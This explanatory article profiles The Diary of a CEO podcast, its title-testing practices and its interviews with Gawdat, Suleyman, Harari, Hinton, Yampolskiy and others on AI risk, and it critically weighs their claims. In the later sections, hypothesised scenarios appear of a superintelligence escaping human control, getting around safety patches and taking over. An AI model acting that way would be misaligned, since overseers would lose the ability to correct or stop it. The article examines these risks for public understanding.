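# The Diary of a CEO podcast and its AI risk episodes

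## What the podcast is and how its episodes are made and titled

*The Diary of a CEO* is a British interview podcast hosted and produced by the entrepreneur Steven Bartlett. Episodes usually run one to two hours, sometimes longer, and come out as audio and as video on YouTube. Most are not about artificial intelligence, but since 2023 Bartlett has held long interviews with some of the best-known people who think AI is dangerous. They include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Roman Yampolskiy, the former Google executive Mo Gawdat, the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critic Tristan Harris.

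Bartlett made his name in social media marketing. Born in Botswana in 1992, he grew up in Plymouth, dropped out of Manchester Metropolitan University after one lecture and co-founded Social Chain, a Manchester marketing agency, in 2014. He left the agency in 2020. In 2021 he became an investor on *Dragons' Den*, a BBC programme where founders pitch for money, and he has since been a guest on its American counterpart, *Shark Tank*. His *Shark Tank* biography, DET Press' *Steven Bartlett*, says his holding company, Steven.com, owns both the podcast and FlightStory, the media and investment company that produces it. Cobb (2026) reported in *Creatorverse* that a 2025 investment round valued Steven.com at $425 million.

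The first episode appeared on 29 September 2017. Bartlett presented it as a chapter of his own diary, about what it takes to be an entrepreneur, and he spoke alone for the first five episodes. The sixth had a guest, Mark Stringer, who ran a web and design agency, and interviews soon became the format. In the Apple Podcasts listing, *The Diary Of A CEO with Steven Bartlett*, he still describes the mission as "an unfiltered journey into the remarkable stories" of influential people. The range of guests has widened a great deal. Keites described the show as "a podcast about the human mind" in *Forking paths in successful lives*, a 2022 review for the British Psychological Society's magazine. Guests now include doctors, nutritionists, comedians and politicians as well as business people, and in October 2026 Bartlett interviewed the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy.

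### The audience

The show grew quickly, and figures for it go out of date within months. In 2022 it passed 10 million downloads in a month for the first time. By December 2024 it had more than a billion streams and 50 million monthly listeners, according to the description of a profile of Bartlett on Dailymotion. A year later Spotify announced that the show had overtaken the American interview show *The Joe Rogan Experience* as its most popular podcast in Britain. It ranked second worldwide and sixth in the United States in Spotify's list for 2026, published on 2 December.

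Counts of the podcast's YouTube subscribers vary widely because they come from different dates, and 12.1 million and 19.1 million are both still cited. In a press release that appeared as Podnews' *The Diary Of A CEO becomes the most-subscribed podcast* (2026), FlightStory put the channel at 21.3 million on 1 November 2026, up by more than 7 million since January, and declared the show the most-subscribed podcast on YouTube's podcast charts. On 13 November the Indian podcaster Raj Shamani announced that he had reached 22 million, against 21.9 million for Bartlett, according to Podnews' *Figuring Out with Raj Shamani becomes first podcast in the world* (2026). The newest count for Bartlett's channel is 22.3 million, a Daily Beast figure that appears in Inquisitr's *Raj Shamani's Figuring Out passes Joe Rogan as YouTube's most-subscribed podcast* (2026), dated 1 December.

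Subscriptions are a poor guide to how many people watch. PodSubs' *The Diary Of A CEO passes Joe Rogan* (2026) reports internal viewing data that FlightStory also released. The channel had about 1.03 billion views between 1 January and 30 October 2026, up from 399 million in the first ten months of 2025. It published only 87 full-length video episodes in that time. The total covers every format, including Shorts, YouTube's short vertical clips, so watching a few seconds of Hinton counts as one view, the same as watching his full hour-and-a-half episode. About 261 million of the views, roughly a quarter, came on audio tracks in languages other than English, led by Spanish and Russian.

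The podcast's income has grown with its audience. Bartlett said in August 2021 that the podcast earned him $1.2 million a year. In October 2026, he told Fortune that it was on track for $60 million in annual revenue (Sataua, 2026, *Steven Bartlett started ‘The Diary of a CEO’ with a $100 microphone*).

### How an episode is packaged

People encounter an episode's packaging before the interview begins. It consists of the title, the thumbnail (the still image that represents the video on YouTube), the written description and the opening clips (a short montage of striking lines from the interview). The Hinton episode of June 2025 is a well-documented example.

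On the audio feed, which supplies podcast apps, the episode's title introduced Hinton as the "Godfather of AI" and continued, "I Tried to Warn Them, But We've Already Lost Control!" The show often uses this pattern, including for episodes on other subjects. A label establishes the guest's authority, and an alarming line follows, often in the first person, as if the guest were speaking. Summify's *Godfather of AI*, a page on a site that summarises videos, lists other recent episodes of the show, including one with an "Iran War Expert" on why the weeks after the midterms "Could Be The Most Dangerous!" and one with the comedian Katt Williams whose title includes the words "They Tied Me To A Pole And Beat Me Bloody Every Week!"

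The episode description in the audio listing, The Diary Of CEO's *Godfather of AI* (2025), opens with two sentences of advertisement, in which Hinton "breaks his silence on the deadly dangers of AI". A sober paragraph then covers his work on neural networks, his Turing Award and his departure from Google in 2023. It is followed by a list of what he explains, with the strongest words in capitals. The list begins with "a real 20% chance AI could lead to HUMAN EXTINCTION", then how speaking out got him "SILENCED".

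The video opens with a series of clips. The machine-written summary in Video Highlight's *Godfather of AI* follows the running order closely enough to show roughly how they work. It begins with Hinton recommending plumbing as a career in a world of superintelligent AI, then moves within a few lines to the dangers of that AI, the gaps in regulation and a warning about existential risk. What looks like the real start of the conversation comes next, on why people call him the godfather of AI. The plumbing advice turns up again much later, in a discussion of what children should do for work, so the editors appear to have taken a half-humorous answer from deep in the interview and put it at the start, beside the most serious warnings.

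The video also includes a promotion for Stan Store, a platform for selling digital products, according to Summify. Video Highlight lists Bartlett talking about his investment in the company. He had become a co-owner the month before.

The same interview has had at least two titles on YouTube. TwinMind's *Godfather of AI*, in a copy from October 2025, has the "Already Lost Control" title. Video Highlight's page, in a copy from April 2026, links to the same video but has the title "They Keep Silencing Me But I'm Trying to Warn Them!" Podex's summary, *Godfather of AI*, also has the "Silencing" title in a copy from May 2026.

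The Summify page makes it unclear whether FlightStory replaced the first title with the second. Its web address contains the "Silencing" title, while its heading has "Already Lost Control". Sites of this kind usually build the address from the title a video has when they first process it, which would mean the title changed from "Silencing" to "Already Lost Control" instead. The title may have gone back and forth, or YouTube may have shown different versions to different people at the same time, but the surviving copies do not settle which.

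One title claims that AI is already out of human hands, while the other implies that somebody is suppressing Hinton. Viewers who started the same 90-minute video in different months could therefore have expected different news.

### Split testing

YouTube lets channels run split tests, or A/B tests, in which different viewers see different thumbnails or titles for the same video and the channel keeps the one that performs best. YouTube (2024) announced the tool for thumbnails in June of that year, and it now covers titles as well. A channel uploads up to three thumbnails, and YouTube shows each to about the same number of viewers. According to Google's *A/B test titles & thumbnails*, the option with the highest watch time goes to all viewers once the test ends. If there is no clear winner, everyone gets the first version the channel uploaded. The channel can also change the title or thumbnail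 by hand afterwards.

Because the tool compares titles by watch time, a title that draws many clicks from people who leave after a minute can lose to one that draws fewer people who stay. This somewhat discourages outright clickbait, but the tool doesn't test accuracy. An exaggerated title wins if the people it attracts keep watching, and many of them probably will when the guest explains things as well as Hinton does.

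Bartlett's staff speak openly, even proudly, about how much they test. In Coconote's interview transcript *Lecture on Podcast Marketing with Grace Andrews*, Andrews, who led the show's marketing in its earlier years on YouTube, says each episode has "like 20 thumbnails being tested", then immediately raises the number to 100. Her figures are loose and hard to square with a tool that takes three at a time, unless the team runs many rounds or tests elsewhere, but they give a sense of the scale. In Sozai's video transcript *Diary Of A CEO Founder Rejected A $100M Deal*, Bartlett credits the show's success to attention to tiny details and to being "willing to test more things" than competitors. He adds that anyone who understood the extent of it would think him a psychopath.

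FlightStory has a "head of failure and experimentation", Grace Miller. She joined before the channel had 100,000 subscribers and was part of the core team that took it past 15 million in four years, according to her speaker biography, Newsrewired's *Grace Miller*. The notes for her March 2026 interview, The Nathan Barry Show's *How I Helped Grow Diary of a CEO to 14M Subscribers*, show that she discusses experiments well beyond thumbnails, including dubbing, chapter markers inside videos, ways to bring viewers back, and an attempt to double the amount of content, which backfired.

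Heavy testing of titles and thumbnails is ordinary practice on YouTube, including among people whose main purpose is to warn the public, though *The Diary of a CEO* can put unusual resources into it. AI in Context, a channel that makes videos about AI risk, works in much the same way. *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails* explains that the channel's team launches each video with a few competing thumbnails, watches the numbers almost continuously for the first few days, and makes new thumbnails and swaps titles in response. The team believes that at least two of the three winning thumbnails for one video did not exist until after launch, because it is so hard to predict what will work.

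### Bartlett's own interests in AI

Bartlett has turned some of this method into an AI product. His company Flightcast sells software for video podcasters, and one of its features suggests titles and descriptions using a system trained on each creator's earlier work. Rox Codes, who is building the service with him, says it turns "the entire Diary of a CEO playbook" into software that any podcaster can use (Tubefilter, 2025).

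Bartlett also makes programmes with AI. In the summer of 2025 he launched *100 CEOs with Steven Bartlett*, an animated documentary series hosted by a clone of his voice. He writes the first drafts of the scripts and AI handles the rest of the production, using technology from Runway, ElevenLabs and Wondercraft, according to People of Color in Tech's *Steven Bartlett’s New Podcast Is Hosted By His AI Clone* (2025). In May 2026 The Observer reported on plans for *Steven's World*, an AI-generated children's show that would repackage lessons from the podcast. In *Bartlett’s AI show for kids adds yet more fuel to the ire*, written for The Independent, Rosseinsky (2026) described an early version in which a young Steven Bartlett leads a troop of talking vegetables who offer advice about mindset and burst into song. The series was due on YouTube and Spotify that summer.

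These ventures use AI to make and sell media, while the companies that his guests worry about most build the most powerful models. It is less clear whether he has money in any of those companies. He also runs an investment fund that backs technology start-ups, and The Times reported in 2024 that the fund had drawn criticism for disclosing too little about its portfolio. He earns money both from AI tools and from interviews about how AI might end badly, so he has no simple motive to exaggerate or downplay the danger.

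### Five terms

The guests share a vocabulary, though they do not always use it in the same way.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Guests on the show define AGI differently, so two forecasts of when it will arrive may be about different things. Superintelligence is AI that is better than all humans in all domains.

Hinton distinguishes the misuse of AI from the danger of a superintelligence that no longer needs people. Misuse is harm that people do with AI, such as committing fraud with a cloned voice or designing a virus, and it does not require the AI to have aims of its own.

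Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop advanced AI systems. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its own future. The second outcome could happen even if everyone survives.

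## Mo Gawdat's warnings from 2023 to 2026, and the Suleyman and Harari interviews

Bartlett was slow to take an interest in AI. Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google's innovation arm, Google X, wrote about both AI and happiness. When he came on the show to promote *Scary Smart*, his 2021 book about AI, Bartlett asked a researcher to prepare questions about happiness instead, because "everyone cares about that". Bartlett says their first conversation, in which Gawdat talked about the death of his son Ali, was the most shared podcast episode on Apple in Britain in 2022. By June 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, Bartlett had changed his mind about AI.

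The new interview came out on 1 June and ran for almost two hours. The title of the audio listing, The Diary Of CEO's *EMERGENCY EPISODE* (2023), continues "Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!" The Singju Post's *Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!* provides a full transcript. In an opening disclaimer, Bartlett calls this probably the most important episode he has recorded, warns that it may upset people and explains that he is publishing it to start a conversation.

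### The word "emergency"

Gawdat did not come up with the "emergency" label. When Bartlett asks near the start whether this is an emergency, he answers, "I don't like the word." He prefers "urgency", and worries that if people panic they will repeat the mistakes of COVID. Bartlett asks again after Gawdat has described the job losses he expects, and Gawdat compares the situation to Tetris, where you put one block in the wrong place and know the game is lost, although you can play on for a few minutes.

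Later Bartlett explains why he keeps returning to the word "emergency". He had read about how big companies lose out to new competitors, and one of the first pieces of advice was to stage a crisis, because people otherwise carry on as before. He thinks climate change shows the same thing. In an anonymous poll he ran for a book, most respondents said they would take $1,000 even if it meant adding a year of private-jet emissions to the air. On Bartlett's third attempt, Gawdat concedes that the situation is "beyond an emergency". Near the end Gawdat complains, apparently in good humour, "you get me to say things I don't want to say."

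Gawdat accepted the label only after Bartlett had pressed it on him. Bartlett's reasoning also has a gap, because a chief executive who stages a crisis can tell the staff what to do next, while Gawdat can only suggest that listeners protest, learn to use AI, refuse to work on the harmful kinds and enjoy the present. Bartlett himself says that frightening news moves some people to act and leaves others panicking or paralysed, and that he can't avoid this.

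### AI as a child

Gawdat traces his alarm to an experiment at Google X in which robotic arms repeatedly failed to pick up children's toys. One Friday he saw an arm lift a yellow ball, and joked that the company had spent millions of dollars on it. By Monday every arm was picking up every yellow ball, though nobody had told them how. He says this was when he decided to leave.

He also concludes that such machines are sentient, but his definitions are too broad to support this. He defines fear, for example, as the judgement that a future moment is less safe than the present one, and a program could make that judgement without feeling anything.

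His main argument consists of what he calls "inevitables". The first is that nobody will stop AI, because rivals don't trust each other. An open letter signed by Elon Musk and others had recently called for a pause. As Gawdat tells it, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replied that he could not stop, because his company would suffer if others carried on. Gawdat adds that even if the big companies all agreed to stop, a 14-year-old in a garage would still be writing code. Tristan Harris later based much of his own interview on the same race dynamics.

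Gawdat's second inevitable is that machines will become far more intelligent than people, a billion times more by 2045. The third is that bad things will happen, by which he mostly means things people will do with AI, such as hacking banks or replacing their workers. He expects one person who has mastered AI to do the work of ten who have not.

Gawdat's hope rests on a fourth "inevitable", that greater intelligence leads to less destruction. He says people would protect a village from a tiger by killing the tiger, while life itself would supply more gazelles on the far side of the village. He thinks a machine much cleverer than us would not need to kill people either, though it might restrict how we live. He also says AI learns its values from how people treat it and each other, so people should act like good parents. His example is Superman, who became a hero because the Kents raised him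 to protect others, and would have become a villain if they had sent him out to rob banks. Gawdat reckons it would be enough for 1% of people to set a good example. He calls this "my calculation" but does not explain how he reached it.

Bartlett finds the weak point in Gawdat's claim that intelligence brings good aims. Speaking as the machine, he reasons that people are worsening global warming, which threatens the machine, so it should deal with the people. Gawdat replies that humans would have caused this by being annoying, which does not answer the objection. As evidence for his claim, he says that people who care about other species seem to him a little more intelligent than those who don't. But he concedes that some intelligent people don't care, and blames their values. If people can be intelligent without having good values, machines presumably can too, so the fourth inevitable is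 only a hope.

Gawdat proposes that governments tax AI-powered businesses at 98%. The tax would slow development a little, and the money would support people who lose their jobs or pay for work on controlling AI. Bartlett objects that developers would move to Dubai, as his friends in cryptocurrency did. Gawdat, who by then is talking about a rate of 70 or 80%, accepts the point and asks, "Did I ever say we have an answer to this?" He adds that companies could avoid the tax by no longer calling their products AI. The proposal also conflicts with his own first inevitable, since a country that imposed the tax would slow down while its rivals did not.

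### Zero percent, and hiding by 2037

Although the episode is about the dangers of AI, Gawdat puts the probability that AI itself destroys humanity at "zero percent, at least not in the next 50, 60, 100 years". He considers two ways it could happen. In "unintentional destruction", an AI removes oxygen from the air to stop its circuits rusting, and people die as insects do when a farmer sprays a field. In "pest control", an AI gets rid of New York's residents to use the city for data centres.

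This is less comforting than it sounds, because his reason is that people would cause a catastrophe first. He argues that humans with killer robots would give the order before the robots decided anything, and that a country might start a war on learning that its enemy had handed its nuclear arsenal to a machine. This is a reason to expect a different disaster, and it reduces the probability to zero only if the human disaster is certain to come first.

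In the same interview, Gawdat says that he and Bartlett will be "in the middle of nowhere" in about ten years, and he calls 2037 a pivotal moment. He says they could be there either because machines have made their work unnecessary or because they are hiding from the machines. When Bartlett asks him near the end to bet on one, Gawdat says they will be hiding from what humans are doing with the machines. He thinks the machines will make things better in the 2040s.

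Gawdat suggests that people without children should wait a couple of years before having any. When Bartlett asks whether AI is the reason, he replies that it is bigger than that and also names the economy, geopolitics and climate change. OECD's *AI Expert Mo Gawdat Warns Against Having Children Due to AI Risks* (2023), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor dated five days after the episode, includes an AI-written summary that lists AI as the only reason. The summary also mentions "existential risks", which Gawdat had put at zero.

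### An IQ of 1,600

In 2023 Gawdat says that ChatGPT has an IQ of 155, close to Einstein's 160, and that GPT-4 is ten times smarter than the version before it. He says another tenfold improvement would mean an IQ of 1,600, perhaps within months.

IQ does not work this way, because a score shows how far someone is from the average, which test makers set at 100 with a standard deviation of 15. A score of 1,600 would be (1,600 − 100) ÷ 15 = 100 standard deviations above the mean. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest among eight billion people should be about 195, a little over six standard deviations up. Nobody is anywhere near 1,600, so there is no one to compare a machine with and the number measures nothing. The scale also has no true zero, so it makes no sense to multiply scores or to say that someone with an IQ of 160 is twice as intelligent as someone with 80.

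By August 2025, Gawdat was using larger numbers. He expected people to borrow 4,000 IQ points from AI within three years, and spoke of AI with an IQ of 60,000, almost 4,000 standard deviations above the mean. He uses the first figure to argue that when everyone has the same powerful assistant, differences in people's own ability will hardly matter. Researchers can test that claim without the figure, by comparing how much AI helps stronger and weaker workers.

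### The return in August 2025

Gawdat's next interview on AI, The Diary Of CEO's *Ex-Google Exec (Mo Gawdat) on AI* (2025), came out on 4 August 2025. Its full title includes the claims that the next 15 years "Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven" and that "Only These 5 Jobs Will Remain!" In The Singju Post's transcript, *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!* (2025), Gawdat says he used to think people could still change course, but now believes that a dystopia lasting 12 to 15 years is unavoidable, with signs of it in 2026 and a clear decline from 2027. He also says he has begun building AI products. His relationship start-up has a tiny team that uses a lot of AI, and he says it would once have needed 350 developers.

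The producers describe AI as causing "global collapse", but Gawdat describes a "human-induced dystopia using AI", in which leaders and company owners use the technology to fight wars, watch people and keep the profits. The five jobs are harder to identify. Gawdat lists five roles that will remain (musicians, authors, artists, entertainers and comedians), but he then immediately recommends plumbing for the next five to ten years. Elsewhere he says the best software developers and architects will keep their work for a while, as will people whose jobs depend on human connection.

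Bartlett presses Gawdat hardest on jobs. He suggests that cheaper software might create work, just as the coal industry grew when coal became cheaper to use and people found more uses for it. Gawdat has just said that he is not sure about anything, but he calls the idea that new jobs will replace old ones "100% crap". He challenges Bartlett to name a new job that AI or a robot could not do. Bartlett offers his girlfriend's breathwork retreats. Gawdat asks who her customers are, and Bartlett admits that they are probably accountants or similar.

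Gawdat's best argument in the interview is that jobs based on human contact still need customers with incomes, and there may be too few of those customers if office workers lose their jobs. But this assumes the mass unemployment that he and Bartlett are arguing about. When Bartlett suggests that people have predicted ruin from every big invention, Gawdat says, "It could be. I'm begging that I'm wrong."

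Gawdat's solution is to put AI in charge. He expects leaders to hand decisions to it because their rivals will, and he thinks this will save us. He argues that intelligence tries to create order with as little waste as possible, and that killing people is wasteful. Bartlett asks whether an efficient AI would object to people using health services, or to his having children. Gawdat answers that life creates abundance through more life. But efficiency only concerns how a machine reaches its goal, and a machine whose goal had no place for people might well treat them as waste. Gawdat wants countries to build AI together, on the model of CERN, the European physics laboratory, and expects the world to end up with a single AI "brain".

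Two days later, Burleigh (2025) reported on the interview for Fortune in *AI is gutting workforces*. A caption in the article describes Gawdat as warning that even "evil" government leaders are at risk of being replaced. In the interview, though, he presents this as a hope, saying that replacing the "evil people at the top" with AI is the only way to a better place.

### What happened to the forecasts

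Gawdat returned in June 2026. He now said that AGI was already here and that 30% of jobs would be gone by 2027. He still saw the people in charge as the main danger.

Some of Gawdat's earlier short-term forecasts were wrong. In June 2023 he expected governments to be paying workers displaced by AI within a year, as Britain's furlough scheme had paid people during COVID, but none did. He thought GPT-5 could be months away, but OpenAI released it in August 2025, three days after his second AI episode came out. He also bet that Bartlett would be interviewing an AI within two years. *100 CEOs*, the series with Bartlett's cloned voice, came close in the summer of 2025, but the AI was the host rather than the guest. His forecast about originality was much better. He said in 2023 that AI would very soon come up with things nobody had known, and it has since solved mathematical problems that had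 been open for decades.

Gawdat's AGI prediction is harder to judge because he changes both the date and the definition. In August 2025 he says that in 2023 he predicted AGI for 2027, and that he now expects it by 2026 at the latest. Later in the same interview he says he always predicted 2025 or 2026, and that by his own definition AGI has already arrived, because AI outperforms him at everything he can do. The June 2023 episode gives no date for AGI, but there he sets a higher bar, describing it as one or more brains "massively more intelligent than humans", which is closer to superintelligence. By the usual definition of AGI, his claim that it has arrived is at least arguable in December 2026.

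The jobs forecast looks much less accurate. Employment data for 2026 show some damage to young people's prospects in exposed occupations, but nowhere near a 30% loss of jobs. The slide into dystopia is not predicted until 2027, and the billionfold intelligence not until 2045, though there may be no way to measure it.

### Suleyman on containment

In the 2025 interview Gawdat borrows the term "pessimism aversion" from an earlier guest, Mustafa Suleyman, to describe the tendency to avoid thinking about bad outcomes. Suleyman co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and the start-up Inflection AI in 2022. His interview came out on 4 September 2023, the week he published *The Coming Wave*, a book about AI and synthetic biology.

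The full title of The Diary Of A CEO's *Google DeepMind Co-founder* (2023) includes the words "AI Could Release A Deadly Virus", which presents AI as the culprit. In Suleyman's darkest scenario, however, people would use AI as a tool to experiment with engineered pathogens and release, by accident or on purpose, something more contagious or more lethal. He also thought AI might one day pursue aims of its own, but in 2023 he expected this to become a serious concern only in perhaps eight to twelve years.

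Suleyman's answer is containment, which means societies keeping the ability to monitor, limit and if necessary shut down a technology. He thinks history shows how hard this is. Rowe (2025), in *FROM THE PAGE*, reprints a passage of the book in which Suleyman argues that inventors cannot control what follows from their inventions. In his comparison, the people who built the atomic bomb had as little power to prevent nuclear war as Henry Ford had to prevent car crashes. In Roland Berger's *AI and society*, an interview for the consultancy, he adds that technologies have always spread, and that geopolitical competition, money and an open research culture now push AI forward. In his view, containment therefore "looks almost impossible", but it "must be possible, for all our sakes".

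In the second statement, Suleyman says how badly he thinks we need containment, but he doesn't show that it is possible. The practical case rests on the book's ten steps, which include much more safety research, outside audits, treaties and using the few suppliers of advanced chips to gain time. None of the steps requires every rival to stop, so they fit Gawdat's first inevitable better than a 98% tax does.

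Suleyman also wanted limits on the open release of future, more powerful models. In 80,000 Hours' *Getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, recorded around the book's publication, he stands by this view despite the "heat" it had brought him. The company he was running kept its own models closed, so the limits would have had little effect on it. That is a reason to examine the proposal carefully, but it doesn't reduce the danger from engineered viruses.

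### Harari on language and institutions

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari discussed power in his 2024 interview. That September he published *Nexus*, a history of information networks. In it he argues that AI is an agent because it can make decisions and produce new ideas by itself. He describes earlier inventions as tools, since a printing press cannot choose what to print and an atom bomb cannot choose a target.

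AI also works in language, which Harari believes holds institutions together. Money, laws and religions have force because many people believe the same stories about them. An AI that handles language better than people do could gain power inside banks, courts and the media without robots, because people let it decide who gets a loan or what millions of others read.

A main example in *Nexus* is Facebook's role in Myanmar in 2016 and 2017. The company had set its algorithms to increase engagement, and posts that provoked outrage did this well, so the algorithms promoted hatred of the Rohingya minority, although nobody at Facebook had asked for that. No person chose which individual posts to promote, which is enough for Harari's argument. The argument does not require AI to be conscious or to want anything. Still, "agent" may be too strong a word for the software, since people at Facebook chose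 its target and could have changed it.

Harari and Gawdat therefore both expect people to hand decisions to AI. Gawdat hopes that leaders will do this, because he trusts AI's intelligence to make it kind. Harari fears that institutions will do it gradually, until the people who depend on them can no longer understand or challenge the decisions.

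## The 2025 interviews with Hinton, Yampolskiy, Harris, Russell and Bengio

Gawdat and Harari worry mainly about what leaders and institutions will do with AI. Between June and December 2025, Bartlett interviewed five people who also fear that nobody will be able to control AI. They disagree about how likely that is and whether anyone can prevent it, far more than the episode titles suggest.

### Why Hinton thinks digital minds have the advantage

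In *I Tried to Warn Them, But We’ve Already Lost Control!*, which The Diary of a CEO published on 16 June 2025, Hinton says that misuse accounts for most of the risks from AI and all of the short-term ones. He talks mainly about the other danger, a superintelligence that no longer needs humans, because so many people ask him whether it is real.

Hinton also takes the misuse of AI seriously. He has spread his family's savings across three Canadian banks in case a cyberattack brings one down, and he thinks a small cult could design a set of dangerous viruses for a few million dollars. Autonomous weapons worry him even if they work as intended. He thinks a powerful country that lost robots instead of soldiers would face fewer protests at home, so it would invade its neighbours more often.

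The danger from superintelligence became real to Hinton towards the end of his ten years at Google, when he was trying to run language models on analog hardware to save energy. He saw how much digital systems gain from being exact copies of each other. A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the strengths of the connections between its artificial neurons. Identical copies can each read a different part of the internet and then average their weights, so that every copy learns what any of them has learned. No two human brains are wired alike, so people have to put what they know into sentences instead. Hinton reckons that people pass on perhaps 10 bits of information a second, while the copies exchange trillions. If a digital system's hardware is destroyed, the system can also run again on new hardware, as long as someone has stored the weights.

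This explains how AI could come to know far more than any person, but not how much more intelligent it will become. Hinton acknowledges that training on human data might stop AI from getting much smarter than humans. He guesses that superintelligence will arrive in 10 to 20 years, but says it could take 50.

It also leaves open whether AI would want to get rid of us, and Hinton relies on analogies to address this. He compares today's AI to a tiger cub. It is cuddly now, but its owner had better be sure it will never want to kill anyone. His only example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother, and he says evolution put a lot of work into that. He wants researchers to find out how to build AI that never wants to take over, because he sees no way to stop a superintelligence that wants to.

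### "Already Lost Control"

Hinton often gives a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe us out, but he tells Bartlett that the number is "just gut". He places it between two positions he considers extreme. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who once worked under him, is confident that people will stay in charge because they will build AI to be obedient. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for over two decades, is sure that it will kill everyone if anybody builds it. The Diary Of A CEO's description gives Hinton's guess as "a real 20% chance", which is the top of his range. Hinton had used the word "real" to describe the risk rather than the number.

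Hinton never says in the interview that we have already lost control. He closes by saying "there's still a chance" of developing AI that won't want to take over, and when Bartlett asks whether he is hopeful, he says he is agnostic. The phrase "I Tried to Warn Them" in the title doesn't match the interview either, since Hinton says that other people saw the danger 20 years ago and that he was slow to recognise it.

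According to the description, Hinton was also "SILENCED" for speaking out, but the closest he comes to describing censorship is a remark that people who work for a big company censor themselves. He says he left Google mainly because he was 75, wanted to retire and was making more mistakes when he programmed. He chose the date so that he could talk freely at a conference at MIT, but Google had encouraged him to stay and work on AI safety. The description also refers to his "deep REGRET" about AI. Hinton says he is sad about where AI might lead but doesn't feel particularly guilty, because nobody 40 years ago expected such fast progress. He does regret spending too little time with his wife and children.

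An accurate title could still have been alarming. Hinton also says in the interview that AI will take over if people fail to solve the problem, and that when he is slightly depressed he thinks "people are toast".

### Yampolskiy's case that control is impossible

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, goes much further than Hinton. In his interview of 4 September, The Diary of a CEO's *These Are The Only 5 Jobs That Will Remain In 2030* (2025), he argues that companies know how to make AI more capable, by adding computing power and data, but that nobody knows how to make it safe. He says capability grows exponentially while safety improves slowly at best, so the gap keeps widening. He also argues that most safety work consists of patches that users soon find ways around, and that a superintelligence would think of moves its makers could not predict and therefore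 could not block.

Yampolskiy adds that people would get no second chance. If a superintelligence had a 1% chance of escaping control each year, for example, the chance of people staying in control for a century would be about 37% (0.99^100), and over longer periods it would approach zero. He therefore thinks safety would have to be perfect for ever, which he compares to a perpetual motion machine.

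The main objection is that the conclusion depends on the yearly risk staying high. At 0.01% a year, people would have a 99% chance of surviving the century, and if better methods kept reducing the risk, disaster might never become likely. Yampolskiy has good reasons to say that nobody can guarantee perfect control, but adequate control may still be possible. His comparison of growth rates is also loose, because safety has no agreed unit and AI may speed up safety research too. The objection is a good reason to reject his certainty, but the risk still warrants concern because nobody has shown how to achieve adequate control of a superintelligence.

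The full title also includes "Proof We're Living In a Simulation!", though the description uses the weaker phrase "almost certainly". Yampolskiy argues from probability, on the premise that simulated worlds would greatly outnumber the real one.

### The five jobs, and what employers have done

The title of Gawdat's episode, released exactly a month earlier, also referred to five remaining jobs, and he did list five roles. Yampolskiy instead describes one broad kind of work that customers prefer a human to do, such as accounting for a rich person who likes having a human accountant.

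Yampolskiy expects AI to be capable of most computer work by about 2027, with humanoid robots catching up around 2030, and he talks about 99% unemployment. But he adds that people often don't use a technology just because it exists. Engineers had videophones in the 1970s, for example, but hardly anyone owned one until the smartphone. With this caveat, he is forecasting what AI could do rather than how many people will lose their jobs. The caveat is missing from the opening clips and from the description, in which AI "will take 99% of jobs".

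Hinton gives a better account of why some jobs are more exposed than others. His niece answers complaints to a health service, and a chatbot has cut the time she needs for each letter from 25 minutes to five. Her employer now needs a fifth as many people for this work, because faster replies don't lead to more complaints. But if doctors became five times as efficient, people would get more healthcare. Hinton thinks that most jobs are like his niece's and that huge job losses are more likely than not. The size of the losses depends on how jobs divide between the two types, and he offers no data on this. He suggests plumbing as a safer job, but Yampolskiy expects robots to be able to do it by 2030.

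In his interview that November, Harris said Stanford research based on payroll data showed a 13% job loss among young workers in AI-exposed jobs. The figure measures how far their employment had fallen relative to that of other workers, not how many people AI had put out of work. In August 2026 the same researchers, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The title of their paper begins *No Widespread Displacement*. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, and youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure.

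These studies measure what employers have done, so they can't refute a forecast of what AI will be capable of in 2030, but they are evidence against the version in the description. AI has become far more capable since the interview without anything like a matching loss of jobs. So far, Yampolskiy's caveat has been more accurate than his headline number.

### Why the companies keep going

Tristan Harris was a design ethicist at Google and co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns for technology that serves people better. In 2013 he warned colleagues at Google that products designed to hold attention would leave people distracted and divided, even if nobody intended it. He applies the same reasoning to AI in *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!*, an episode of The Diary of a CEO published on 27 November 2025.

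Harris says that an advance in rocketry mostly helps rocketry, but an advance in general intelligence would help every science, business and army at once. Whoever developed it first might keep the lead for good, especially if AI took over AI research and began to improve itself. People who believe this worry less about job losses and security risks than about a worse rival winning, so every company has a reason to cut corners. People with good intentions have also sped up the race by starting rival companies. OpenAI's founders didn't trust Google with AI, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was not careful enough.

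Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, says chief executives have told him that investors would replace them if they stepped back, according to *AI CEOs Are Playing Russian Roulette With Humanity*, TeamDay's summary of his interview. If they are right, persuading one of them to stop would achieve very little, and only a rule that applied to every company would work. Russell also describes an unnamed executive who regards a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case, because governments would then regulate AI.

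Much of the evidence about what executives think is hearsay. Harris mentions a co-founder of a leading company who would accept a 20% chance of everyone dying for an 80% chance of utopia. Bartlett replies that a friend told him almost exactly the same thing about the founder of "maybe the biggest AI company in the world". Both stories may come from the same conversation, in which case neither confirms the other. The argument from incentives does not depend on these stories, because the companies compete openly.

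Bartlett raises the usual objection that China would carry on if America slowed down. Harris replies that nobody knows how to control the AI that companies are racing to build, so China would also be building something it couldn't control, and its leaders value control above almost everything. This is a good argument for talks, but it works only if both governments believe it. A government that expects to control its own system, or fears that its rival will control its own, still has a reason to race.

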